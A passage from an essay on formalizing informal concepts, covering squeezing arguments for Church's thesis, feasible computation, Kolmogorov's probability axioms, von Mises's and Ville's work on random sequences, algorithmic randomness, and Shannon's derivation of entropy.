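*Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010) applies the method to computation. The raw idea of what "can be computed" leaves open who or what does the computing, under which laws of physics, and whether it matters how long it takes. Smith sharpens this to the concept of a function we can compute with an algorithm, his word for an effective method. Each step must be simple, and he takes this to imply at least that some fixed, finite level of ability is enough for every step, so the person following the algorithm never has to get cleverer along the way.

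Smith uses the recursive functions for S, since a clerk can compute all of them by following a Turing machine's rules. N is harder to find. Turing's analysis may not supply it, because he assumed a tape of fixed shape, while people who calculate by hand insert extra sheets in the middle of their work and throw others away. A necessary condition that assumes a tape might therefore exclude a genuine algorithm, or at least leave room for doubt about whether it does.

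Smith uses a much looser condition, which the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky worked out in the 1950s. In a Kolmogorov–Uspensky machine, the workspace is a network of cells. Each cell holds a symbol from a finite alphabet and has a limited number of labelled arrows leading to other cells. At each step, the machine works only on the patch of cells within a certain number of arrows of a central cell. It replaces this patch with a new one, which can have different symbols, extra cells and a different pattern of arrows, and then moves the centre of activity by at most a certain number of arrows. A finite list of instructions determines both the replacement and the move. Each limit must stay fixed for a given algorithm, but it can be as large as we like.

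No clerk could take such a step, but this is harmless for a necessary condition, because N is allowed to cover too much. N fails only if it covers too little, so Smith asks how a real algorithm could break each condition. Turing had already explained why an algorithm could not use infinitely many symbols. If the active patch could grow or the jumps could lengthen without limit, the steps would eventually demand more than any fixed level of ability. The workspace can have any structure that a person of fixed ability could navigate, and the instructions can take any finite form. Gurevich, in *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, attributes an even stronger thesis to Kolmogorov and Uspensky, that every computation made of restricted local actions, performed one at a time, is itself the computation of one of their machines.

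We still have to prove that every function these machines can compute is recursive. The machine's state is finite at each moment, so we can code it as a single number. A primitive recursive function then gives the code of the state after j steps on input n. To find the output, we try j = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the machine has stopped, then decode the answer from its final state. This open-ended search is the only part that is not primitive recursive, and the recursive functions include functions defined by such searches. So every N is S, which completes the squeezing argument.

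The proof still works if the limits on the machine grow, as long as some primitive recursive function of the input and the number of steps bounds their growth. A clerk whose attention span kept increasing in this way, but who still followed a finite list of instructions, would compute only recursive functions. Such growth is therefore not enough to support Gödel's hope that a constantly developing mind might escape Turing's analysis.

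### The axiomatic route

Gödel had urged Church to find axioms for effective calculation, and Kreisel considered this one of the really important open problems. Dershowitz and Gurevich proposed four postulates and derived Church's thesis from them. *Exact Exploration* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich 2009) illustrates the postulates with a program that sorts a list of numbers.

The first postulate is that an algorithm moves from state to state, and each state determines the next. The sorting program has to store its current positions in the list, because it has no other record of what it has done. The second is that a state is a mathematical structure, meaning some objects with operations and relations on them, and that the algorithm can't depend on anything else about those objects. The program can check whether one entry is larger than another, but its steps can't depend on how the computer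 stores the entries. The third is that a fixed, finite description governs every transition. However long the list is, the sorting program's next step depends on the same few things, such as its two current positions and the entries there.

Besides clerks, these three postulates cover constructions with compass and straightedge and idealized algorithms that do exact arithmetic on real numbers. The fourth postulate narrows the scope to effective computation by requiring that the algorithm start with only undeniably computable operations. It can't, for instance, start with a ready-made test for whether an equation has whole-number solutions. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that any function from numbers to numbers that satisfies all four postulates is recursive, so the postulates serve as N.

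Smith's condition is easier to picture, while the postulates make fewer assumptions about what an algorithm works on. Someone who doubts that every useful data structure fits into a network of cells and arrows might find the postulates more convincing. Both arguments depend on the claim that everything we would call an algorithm meets the conditions.

That claim is safest for the algorithms people had in mind in the 1930s. Gurevich notes in *Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True* that the 2008 proof covers only sequential algorithms, the only kind in the 1930s. Computer scientists now also use parallel, distributed, probabilistic, quantum and learning algorithms, and he rejects the thesis when "algorithm" includes every kind. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the word now covers more than the concept he and Dershowitz axiomatized, and a squeeze on the narrower concept doesn't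 carry over to the wider one.

### Is it a proof?

Bringsjord and Sundar G., in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, call Smith's argument ingenious but reject it on three grounds. One of them had earlier argued that the thesis is false as well as unprovable, because human minds can hypercompute, or solve problems that no Turing machine can. Smith's three levels provide an answer to the point about minds, because an enthusiast for hypercomputation is sharpening the raw idea of computability in a different direction. A mathematician who simply saw the answer to a problem that no algorithm could solve would not have found it by a procedure whose every step is idiot-proof. To refute the squeezing argument, a critic needs an algorithm that a person of fixed, limited ability could follow but that breaks one of Kolmogorov and Uspensky's conditions.

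Timothy Chow's objection is harder to dismiss. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow accepted that squeezing arguments contain mathematics but denied that every step is mathematical. We can prove that any set that contains S and lies within N equals both. But to conclude anything about the informal concept, we must first affirm that its extension contains S and lies within N, which no mathematical proof establishes.

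Smith replies that, by this standard, the diagonal argument about primitive recursive functions isn't a proof either, since it also relies on an unproved statement about what a clerk can calculate. Yet textbooks call its conclusion a theorem. A determined critic can accept this consequence. According to Dershowitz and Gurevich, the philosopher Janet Folina won't use the word "proof" even for the easy argument that every recursive function is computable.

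Dean and Kurokawa show how to write out Kreisel's argument formally, with "valid" as an undefined predicate and the claims "every provable sentence is valid" and "every valid sentence is true in all models" as axioms about it. The conclusion then follows by ordinary deduction. Chow is right about where the non-mathematical part of the argument lies, but that part is now much smaller. We have to judge two one-way claims, each chosen because it is easy to accept, instead of whether an informal concept and a formal one match exactly, which is hard to see directly. Anyone who still doubts the result must say which of the two claims is false, and for validity in virtue of form, either is difficult to deny.

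*Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* (Bezerra and Venturi, 2021) objects that a squeezing argument doesn't single out one informal notion. *Logics, Interpretations and Informal Rigor* (Bezerra, 2025) goes through the cases. First-order logic fits Kreisel's notion of truth in all structures and two notions from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro. In one, the meanings of the logical words make it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. In the other, a chain of legitimate steps with no gaps leads from the premises to the conclusion. These notions differ, but each can be squeezed between the same formal conditions. Intuitionistic logic, which requires constructive proofs, also fits several informal notions.

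This is a good objection to the view that a squeeze reveals what "valid" means, but it doesn't affect the claim that the extensions are the same, which is all the schema establishes. Together, the squeezes show that Shapiro's notions and Kreisel's agree on every first-order argument, just as the triangles with equal sides are the triangles with equal angles. The notions can disagree in second-order logic, which has no completeness theorem.

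Conversely, Bezerra argues that a given informal notion fits only one logic. Suppose that a formula is provable in one logic but not in another. If a squeeze shows that the informal notion coincides with provability in the first logic, then the formula is valid in the informal sense, so the notion can't also coincide with provability in the second. A successful squeeze therefore excludes formal definitions with different extensions, but not rival accounts of what the notion means.

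### A near miss: feasible computation

Feasible computation, meaning what we can compute in practice, is close to computability, but nobody has pinned it down in the same way. Computer scientists usually identify it with P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can decide in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 100 symbols, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any polynomial, is about 10³⁰. This identification is called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who both tentatively proposed it in 1965.

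*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) reviews the usual evidence for that thesis. Reasonable variants of the Turing machine all give the same class P, and combining two polynomial-time algorithms in the ordinary ways gives another polynomial-time algorithm. Polynomials with enormous exponents also seem to be rare in useful problems. For linear programming, which means maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, the first polynomial-time method took time proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of variables, and was too slow for practical use. Later methods reduced the exponent to about 2.4.

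None of this shows that P contains exactly the feasible problems, and the easy one-way claims that a squeeze needs are missing. It isn't obvious that every problem in P is feasible, because P includes problems that take at least n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. It also isn't obvious that every feasible problem is in P or its counterpart for functions. Many people would call it feasible to compute the nth Fibonacci number, since the method is just repeated addition. But if n is a billion, n has only 30 binary digits, while the answer has nearly 700 million. Just writing the answer takes a number of steps exponential in the length of the input.

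Ladha and colleagues wanted a better argument, so they adapted the three strongest ones for the Church–Turing thesis. They took the clerk from Turing's argument and gave him only a feasible amount of paper and a feasible number of steps. The rest of Turing's analysis still holds and yields a Turing machine with a feasible limit on its running time, but it doesn't show that this limit is a polynomial.

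The version based on Gandy's machines has a similar limitation. Suppose that a mechanical device has size at most f(n) and runs for at most f(n) steps. A Turing machine may need about f(n) steps to imitate each step of the device, so the whole imitation may take about f(n)² steps. To conclude that the imitation is feasible, we have to assume that the square of a feasible limit is also feasible, which Ladha and colleagues admit they cannot justify. Even if they could, the assumption would not single out the polynomials, because some larger classes are also closed under squaring. These include classes containing limits such as n^(log n), which eventually exceed every polynomial.

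Kripke's argument relied on Hilbert's thesis about first-order logic, and the feasible version needs a corresponding premise about feasible mathematics. The natural candidate is the theory PV, which the computer scientist Stephen Cook built around the polynomial-time functions. But the existing arguments that PV captures feasible mathematics assume the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, so using them would be circular. Without that assumption, we get some restricted theory of arithmetic, but we can't tell which.

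Part of the reason is that Turing only had to separate the finite from the infinite. He didn't need to know how many symbols or states of mind the clerk had, only that the number was finite. The limits of feasibility lie somewhere among the finite quantities, and they are vague in the way that the limits of "tall" are. If a calculation is feasible, one that is a single step longer seems feasible too, yet some calculations are too long to be feasible.

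Ladha and colleagues also argue that a sharper version must fail in principle unless someone first makes a major advance in mathematics. Suppose the clerk has a coin and is allowed occasional mistakes. The corresponding formal class is BPP, which contains the problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time by using random choices, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on each input. (The exact figure doesn't matter, because the machine can repeat the calculation and take the majority answer.) Every problem in P is in BPP, but whether the converse holds was an open question when they wrote, although most computer scientists believe that it does. An argument as convincing as Turing's that feasible computation is exactly P would have to settle whether a clerk with a coin can feasibly solve anything that a clerk without one can't, and therefore whether P equals BPP. Specialists have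 tried for decades to answer such questions, so we shouldn't expect to answer them by reflecting on the word "feasible". Ladha and colleagues make similar points about quantum computers and other models.

This reasoning is convincing for the raw idea of feasibility, which includes whatever people can do in practice, such as tossing coins, but less so for a sharpened concept. We could consider only clerks without coins, argue that what they can feasibly compute is P, and leave open whether coins would help. Church and Turing likewise each had a definition of computability before anyone had proved the two equivalent. So the open problems don't rule out every squeezing argument. But we would still need a reason to limit the clerks to polynomial time, and the only one available is to assume that limit, which makes the argument trivial.

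Researchers use P anyway because they can build on it. In cryptography, for example, knowing a secret means holding the solution to a problem that is infeasible to solve but feasible to check. Using this definition, with "feasible" meaning polynomial time, cryptographers have designed protocols that let someone prove they know a secret without revealing it.

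## Probability: axioms accepted for what they made provable

Mathematicians adopted the modern definition of probability because they could prove things with it, which is much the same reason cryptographers use P. The earlier definition had lasted two centuries. In the 1710s, Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham De Moivre defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of cases. A die has six cases, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. The basic rules follow by counting. For example, if two events can't both happen, no case is counted for both, so their probabilities add.

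Critics complained that defining probability by counting equally likely cases was circular, because "equally likely" seems to mean "having the same probability". The definition also doesn't work for a loaded die. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for axioms for probability, and several mathematicians proposed some over the next three decades. The axioms that lasted come from a 62-page book that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Historians usually call it the *Grundbegriffe* ("basic concepts"), after the first word of its German title.

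### The six axioms

Kolmogorov starts with a set E of possible outcomes and a collection F of subsets of E, which he calls events. For one throw of a die, E is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and the event "even" is {2, 4, 6}. His axioms, which Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, reproduce from the German, amount to this:

- I. F is a field of sets: if A and B are events, so are "A or B" (A ∪ B), "A and B" (A ∩ B) and "A but not B".
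- II. E itself is an event.
- III. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a number no smaller than 0.
- IV. P(E) = 1.
- V. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).
- VI. If A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ ... are events, each containing the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0 as n grows.

These axioms determine how probabilities combine but leave open what a probability is. Suppose someone throws a die, covers it with a cup and gives probability 1/6 to a six. The 1/6 could be a frequency, meaning that in a long series of throws, about a sixth come up six. It could also be the person's degree of belief about how this one die landed. In that case, they would consider £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £6 if the die shows a six. Eagle's *Probability and Randomness* calls it a commonplace that there are many sorts of probability.

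The axioms also fit things that nobody would call probabilities. If E is a farm and P(A) is the share of its area in region A, all six hold. They also allow more than one function for the same set of outcomes, since a loaded die with probability 1/2 for a six and 1/10 for each other number satisfies them as well as a fair die does. So although the axioms are a list of requirements, they don't pass the requirements test, which is met only by a list that exactly one definition satisfies.

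### Two principles for applying the axioms

Kolmogorov was a frequentist, and in two pages of the book he stated two principles for relating the mathematics to experience. Principle A is that if we repeat the same conditions a large number of times, n, and an event happens m times, we can be practically certain that m/n is close to the event's probability. Principle B is that if an event's probability is very small, we can be practically certain that it won't happen on a single trial. We have to name the event in advance. Otherwise Principle B would fail whenever we tossed a coin fifty times, since every sequence of results has probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and one of them happens.

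*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces Principle B back to Bernoulli. In 1843, Antoine-Augustin Cournot added that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only through this principle. Émile Borel proposed treating a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on the human scale and one of 10⁻⁵⁰ as negligible on the cosmic scale.

Principle A looks redundant, because we can apparently derive it from Principle B and the axioms. Suppose an event has probability p on each of n independent trials. Kolmogorov's proof of the law of large numbers shows that the probability that m/n differs from p by more than ε is at most

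p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

The second step holds because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, its value at p = 1/2. For 10,000 trials and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1/(4 × 10,000 × 0.0025) = 0.01. So if we toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the probability that the share of heads falls outside 45% to 55% is at most 1%. (The true probability is far smaller, because 5 percentage points is ten standard deviations here.) With a million trials, the bound falls to 0.0001. When the bound is small enough, by Principle B we can be practically certain that the frequency will be close to p, which is Principle A.

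Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, considers why Kolmogorov stated both Principle A and Principle B. The derivation of A from B treats n trials as one large experiment and applies B to it, and Kolmogorov may not have wanted to assume that trials always combine in this way. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be. Vovk finds a different explanation most convincing. Principle A describes how to measure a probability, at least in theory, so Kolmogorov could use it to justify his axioms. He couldn't use the law of large numbers for this, because he proved the law from the axioms. In a letter of October 1932, Kolmogorov titled the section "Empirical justification of the axioms", which supports this explanation.

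A small piece of conceptual analysis supports the first five axioms. A frequency m/n is never negative, and it equals 1 for the event E, which happens every time. If A and B can't happen together, and they happen m₁ and m₂ times, then "A or B" happens m₁ + m₂ times and has the frequency m₁/n + m₂/n. Probabilities are close to frequencies, so it is natural to give them the same rules.

People who think that probabilities are degrees of belief need another argument, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave one based on betting. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and someone is willing to buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if an event happens, at 30p for A, 30p for B, and 70p for "A or B". An opponent can sell this person the "A or B" ticket for 70p and buy the other two for a total of 60p. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 10p. They can avoid such losses only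 if their prices obey the addition rule. Frequencies and fair prices are different things, but they follow the same basic rules, which is why people who disagree about what probability means can use the same theorems.

### How the axioms won acceptance

Very little of the mathematics in the *Grundbegriffe* was new. Borel had extended the addition rule to infinitely many events in 1909, and others had separated measure theory, which generalizes length and area, from geometry. Maurice Fréchet, who had done much of that work, said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring the ideas together and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed.

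According to Shafer and Vovk, Kolmogorov's earlier theorems gave him the authority to say so. By age 29 he had proved definitive versions of the strong law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency strays from the probability as trials continue. He knew from his own work which assumptions such proofs required.

Shafer and Vovk also stress Kolmogorov's choice of name. Evgeny Slutsky in 1922 and Kolmogorov himself in 1927 had proposed general theories of additive quantities, and had relied on the classical definition to explain why probability was one of them. In 1933 Kolmogorov called the abstract quantity itself "probability", which Shafer and Vovk describe as a rhetorical achievement. The new name meant that mathematicians no longer had to show that something was a probability before applying the theory to it, because anything that obeyed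 the axioms counted as one.

Mathematicians accepted Kolmogorov's axioms more slowly than is often said. William Feller reviewed Kolmogorov's book enthusiastically in 1934, but Mark Kac, then a student in Lwów, remembered being frightened off by its abstractness. Paul Lévy, a leading French probabilist, never used the axioms in his own research. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, Feller said that most modern theoretical work started from the axioms and challenged anyone to find a relation between probabilities that they did not cover, but other speakers hardly mentioned them. They became dominant only after the Second World War, when Joseph Doob's *Stochastic Processes* (1953) extended them to quantities that vary randomly over time, and textbooks adopted them.

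Mathematicians therefore accepted the axioms mainly because they were fruitful. Even the axioms' defects helped, because repairing them gave younger mathematicians interesting work. But fruitfulness alone doesn't show that a definition fits the informal concept, since many of the same theorems are true of shares of a farm. It is better evidence of fit that all the old rules survived and that nobody seems to have answered Feller's challenge. In 1963 Kolmogorov complained that the axioms had been so successful that many mathematicians had lost interest in how probability applies to the world.

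### The axiom he could not justify

Given the other five axioms, Axiom VI is equivalent to countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of events, no two of which can happen together,

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ ...) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + ...

For example, the first head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss 1 with probability 1/2, on toss 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. By countable additivity, a head comes up eventually with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

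Kolmogorov's argument from frequencies doesn't yield this rule, because we only observe finitely many events. He acknowledged this when he wrote that "we limit ourselves arbitrarily to models that satisfy Axiom VI". His reason was that the limitation had proved expedient in very different investigations. Borel had adopted the rule for a similar reason.

De Finetti objected to countable additivity, and debated the point with Fréchet in 1930. His best-known example is a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with every number equally likely. If each number has the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them add up to more than 1. If each has probability 0, countable additivity makes the total 0, when it should be 1. So countable additivity excludes this lottery, though the first five axioms allow it because they constrain only finite sums. De Finetti thought a person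 could reasonably hold such an opinion, and that mathematical convenience was no reason to forbid it. His betting argument doesn't rule it out either, if each person makes only finitely many bets.

Vovk has found that Axiom VI conflicts with a remark Kolmogorov made a few pages earlier, that an event of probability zero might still turn up in a long enough series of trials. If we fix the number of trials in advance, the remark is wrong even by the first five axioms, because the probability that the event turns up at least once is at most 0 + 0 + ... + 0 = 0. But if we don't fix the number, Vovk shows that those axioms allow the event to have probability 0 on every trial and probability 1 of turning up eventually. The number of the trial on which it first appears then behaves like a draw from an infinite lottery in which each number has probability 0. Axiom VI rules this out, so besides being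 technically convenient, it changes which claims about chance are consistent.

### Conditioning on events of probability zero

Conditional probability was the other weak spot. The usual formula, P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B)/P(A), is undefined when P(A) = 0, yet people often want to condition on such events. If a quantity can take any value in a range, each exact value usually has probability zero, including the one we measure.

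A paradox that goes back to Joseph Bertrand shows the difficulty. Suppose a point chosen at random on the Earth's surface lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. What is the probability that it is within 30° of the equator? If we learned that it was on the circle by measuring its longitude very precisely, it is in a pair of thin wedges that are widest at the equator, and the probability is 1/2. If we learned it by finding that the point was within a metre of the circle, it is in a strip of constant width, and the probability is 1/3. The answers differ even though both regions shrink to the same circle as the measurement improves.

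Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated event of probability zero. We have to specify a set of alternatives it belongs to, such as all the circles through the poles. This was clearer than earlier treatments, but Shafer and Vovk think it cannot fully replace Borel's demand for a realistic account of how someone would make the measurement. In 1948 Jean Dieudonné gave an example in which Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities could not be chosen to satisfy the axioms, and later mathematicians added conditions to exclude such cases. Kolmogorov considered this part of the book the most novel, but nobody at Geneva seems to have known what to do with it.

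### Von Mises's collectives

The main rival to Kolmogorov's approach, proposed by the Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises in 1919, did try to define what a probability is. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises explained that such a theory aims only to describe certain observable phenomena, such as games of chance and attributes that recur in a large population. He denied that probability had anything to do with single cases, such as whether Germany would one day be at war with Liberia.

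Von Mises's theory starts from what he called a collective, an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, states them for coin tosses. First, the frequency of heads must approach a limit, which is defined as the probability of heads. Second, the limit must stay the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule, which may use a toss's position and the results of earlier tosses but not the result of the toss itself. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails meets only the first condition, because taking every other toss, starting with a head, gives only heads. Von Mises based the second condition on the experience of gamblers at Monte Carlo, whose systems for choosing when to bet had all failed.

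Von Mises never said exactly which rules for selecting tosses he accepted. In 1933 Erich Kamke pointed out that if every rule is allowed, there are no collectives. For any sequence with infinitely many heads, some list of numbers matches the positions of the heads, and the rule "take the tosses on this list" selects only heads. Von Mises would have rejected this rule because nobody could construct it. Abraham Wald solved the problem by allowing only a countable set of rules, meaning one whose members we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any one rule fails for a set of sequences with total probability zero, so the sequences that fail under any of the allowed rules also have total probability zero, and almost every sequence is a collective. Wald's argument uses countable additivity, so the rival theory relied on the axiom that Kolmogorov couldn't justify. In 1940 Church proposed allowing exactly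 the computable rules, which was an early use of the new definition of computability outside logic.

### Ville's gambler

In 1939, a year before Church's proposal, the French mathematician Jean Ville published a flaw in collectives that no choice of rules can remove. Ville (2009), in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, recalls wondering whether the selection rules could exclude everything to which classical theory gives probability zero. He proved that they can't. For any countable list of rules, there is a sequence that passes them all with a limiting frequency of 1/2, but in which heads are never in the minority. With a fair coin this has probability zero, because each side takes the lead infinitely often.

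A gambler can get rich on such a sequence. If the list includes all the computable rules, the lead of heads over tails must grow without limit. If it kept returning to some lowest value, then after a certain point every toss made at that value would be a head, and a computable rule could select just those tosses. A gambler who starts with £1 and bets £1 on heads every time has £1 plus the current lead after each toss, so they never run out of money and eventually pass any given sum. The frequency still tends to 1/2 because the lead grows more slowly than the number of tosses. Von Mises's conditions depend only on limiting frequencies, so they don't rule out winnings of this kind.

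Ville proposed replacing selection rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales. A martingale gives the gambler's capital, d(σ), after each finite series of results σ. For a fair coin, it must satisfy d(σ) = (d(σH) + d(σT))/2, where σH and σT are the same series followed by a head or a tail. The gambler can choose how much to stake each time, but can't gain on average. Ville proved that a set of sequences has probability zero exactly when some martingale makes unlimited money on every sequence in it.

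Zaffora Blando follows the logician Michiel van Lambalgen in defending von Mises on the grounds that he wanted only enough randomness to support a frequency theory of probability, and Ville's sequence has a limiting frequency. The defense is fair to his purpose, but he had described his second condition as the impossibility of a gambling system, and Ville's gambler has one. By the case test, the definition misclassifies a hard case. Most mathematicians had made up their minds without this example. At Geneva in 1937, two years before Ville defended his thesis, they accepted Wald's proof that collectives exist, but five leading probabilists spoke against using collectives as a foundation, and apparently nobody spoke in favor.

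### Three definitions of a random sequence

Kolmogorov's axioms do not distinguish random sequences from patterned ones, though the informal concept does. In fifty tosses of a fair coin, a perfect alternation of heads and tails has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, as does any particular jumbled sequence, but we would call only the jumbled one random. In the 1960s and 1970s, mathematicians including Kolmogorov returned to von Mises's question of what makes an individual sequence random. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2019) describes three approaches.

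The first is that a random sequence is typical, meaning it passes every statistical test. Per Martin-Löf defined a test as a series of sets of sequences, U₁, U₂, U₃, …, which a single program can list and in which Uᵢ has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ. For example, Uᵢ could contain the sequences whose first i even-numbered tosses are all heads. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uᵢ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. Such sequences obey the law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm, so Ville's sequence isn't one of them.

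The second approach defines a random sequence as one that cannot be compressed. A short program can print 50,000 ones, but a program that prints the results of 50,000 coin tosses can rarely be much shorter than the list of results. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 binary digits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of length n can be compressed by more than ten digits. An infinite sequence is random in this sense if, for some constant c, the shortest program for its first n digits always has at least n − c digits. The definition also requires that no program be the beginning of another, because otherwise no infinite sequence would qualify.

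The third approach defines a random sequence as unpredictable, meaning that no martingale can make unlimited money betting on it if a computer can approximate the martingale's values from below. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that the first two definitions pick out the same sequences, and Schnorr proved the same for the third.

This looks a lot like the agreement between definitions of computability. The claim that Martin-Löf randomness captures the intuitive concept is called the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, a name similar to the Church–Turing thesis. *Randomness* (2015) reports that researchers on the foundations of randomness consider the problem of formalizing the intuitive notion to be solved.

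### Too many agreements

Schnorr himself had two objections to Martin-Löf's definition. If a computer can approximate a gambler's capital only from below, the gambler may never know how much they have. The winnings could also grow without limit but so slowly that nobody would ever notice. Meeting the first objection gives a definition called computable randomness, and meeting both gives Schnorr randomness. Each step admits more sequences as random. In 2008, Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein made the opposite complaint, that Martin-Löf's definition already admits too many. For some Martin-Löf random sequences, a program can guess each digit, revise the guess finitely many times and end up right. Osherson and Weinstein thought a truly random sequence should have less structure than that, and proposed a stricter definition.

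The agreement between the three approaches can't settle this dispute, because the three approaches also agree for the rival definitions. Zaffora Blando points out that Schnorr randomness, too, has equivalent versions in terms of tests, compression and betting. Franklin and Porter describe an infinite series of increasingly strict definitions, called n-randomness, that starts with Martin-Löf randomness at n = 1. Steven Kautz showed that the three approaches agree for every n, and Martin-Löf's definition was just the first for which anyone proved this.

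The proofs suggest why the definitions keep agreeing. We can turn a test that a sequence fails into a machine that compresses the sequence, and turn the compression back into a test. Similar translations connect tests with betting strategies, and they work at many levels of computing power. So the agreement is good evidence that typicality, incompressibility and unpredictability are versions of one idea. It is almost no evidence about how much computing power the tester should have, which is what Schnorr, Osherson and Weinstein disagree about.

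The agreement test should therefore also check for rival groups of definitions that agree among themselves equally well. Computability had no such rivals for what a clerk can calculate, and Turing's analysis gave it independent support. Randomness has many rival groups, and we have no comparable analysis for choosing among them.

Porter goes further in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016). He rejects all the proposed theses and argues that we shouldn't judge definitions of randomness by whether they capture an intuitive concept. He would ask instead whether a definition captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". Many theorems of ordinary mathematics hold at almost every point, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. A definition of randomness can identify the points at which such a theorem holds, and different theorems call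 for different definitions. For example, an increasing function has a well-defined slope at almost every point. For computable increasing functions on the numbers between 0 and 1, the points at which all of them have a slope are exactly the computably random numbers. If we also allow computable functions that go down, provided that their total rise and fall is finite, the points at which all of them have a slope are exactly the Martin-Löf random numbers.

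## Information: a quantity fixed by requirements, with meaning left out

Porter would judge a definition of randomness by the theorems it serves. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, took much the same attitude to information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). In everyday speech, information is what we learn from a message, for example that a ship has docked. Engineers needed a quantity to work out how much a telegraph or telephone line could carry. In 1928 Ralph Hartley had proposed the logarithm of the number of possible messages, but his measure didn't account for some messages being more common than others.

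Shannon's first step was to leave out meaning. He granted that messages usually have meaning, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The important point for an engineer is that the sender selects the message from a set of possible messages, and the system must work for any of them.

Shannon limited the scope of his theory by excluding meaning, and he could hardly have defined information otherwise. The meaning of the telegram "yes" depends on the question it answers, and how much the recipient learns from it depends on what they already knew. A telegraph company can't measure either, but it can count how often customers use each letter or word. Excluding meaning left Shannon with only a set of options and their probabilities, and mathematicians had already developed probability theory.

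Shannon showed how well probabilities alone could imitate English. To choose each word, he opened a book at random, looked for the previous word and copied the word that followed it. One sample included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Nobody meant anything by it, but a telegraph line would have to carry it in the same way as a real sentence. Presenting the theory to a wider audience, Weaver wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be equivalent in information.

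### Three requirements and one formula

Suppose we know the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ of n options but not which one will occur. Shannon wanted a measure H of how uncertain we are, and thought it reasonable to require three things:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities changes H only slightly.
- Growth: if all the options are equally likely, H increases with their number.
- Consistency: if we split a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is H for the first choice plus the average of H for the second, weighted by how likely we are to face it.

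He proved that the only measures meeting all three have the form

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is a positive constant that merely sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an H of exactly 1. Shannon called H entropy, because the same formula appears in statistical mechanics.

His example of the third requirement has three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The formula gives ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 1.585 + ⅙ × 2.585 = 1.459 bits. We could also choose in two stages. First we toss a fair coin to decide between the first option and the other two. If the toss rules out the first option, we choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the second choice has 0.918 bits, but we make the second choice only half the time, so the total is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits, as before.

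For the proof, let A(n) be the value of H for n equally likely options. We can make a choice among eight options by choosing between two options three times, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). This suggests a logarithm, and the growth requirement rules out any other function. For example, 3¹² = 531,441 lies between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, so 12A(3) lies between 19A(2) and 20A(2), and A(3)/A(2) is between 1.58 and 1.67. With larger powers, both bounds approach log 3/log 2, which is about 1.585.

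For unequal probabilities, we group equally likely options. For example, we can split six such options into groups of three, two and one. Choosing among the six is the same as choosing a group, with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙, and then choosing within it. So log 6 = H(½, ⅓, ⅙) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2, which again gives H = 1.459 bits. This method works for all probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the result to the rest.

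Kolmogorov's axioms allow many probability functions on the same outcomes, but Shannon's three requirements allow only one measure of uncertainty, apart from the choice of unit. Entropy therefore passes the requirements test, and anyone who thinks it's the wrong measure has to reject at least one requirement. The consistency requirement is the most open to doubt, because it's not obvious that uncertainty has to combine as a weighted average.

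### Why Shannon relied on the coding theorems

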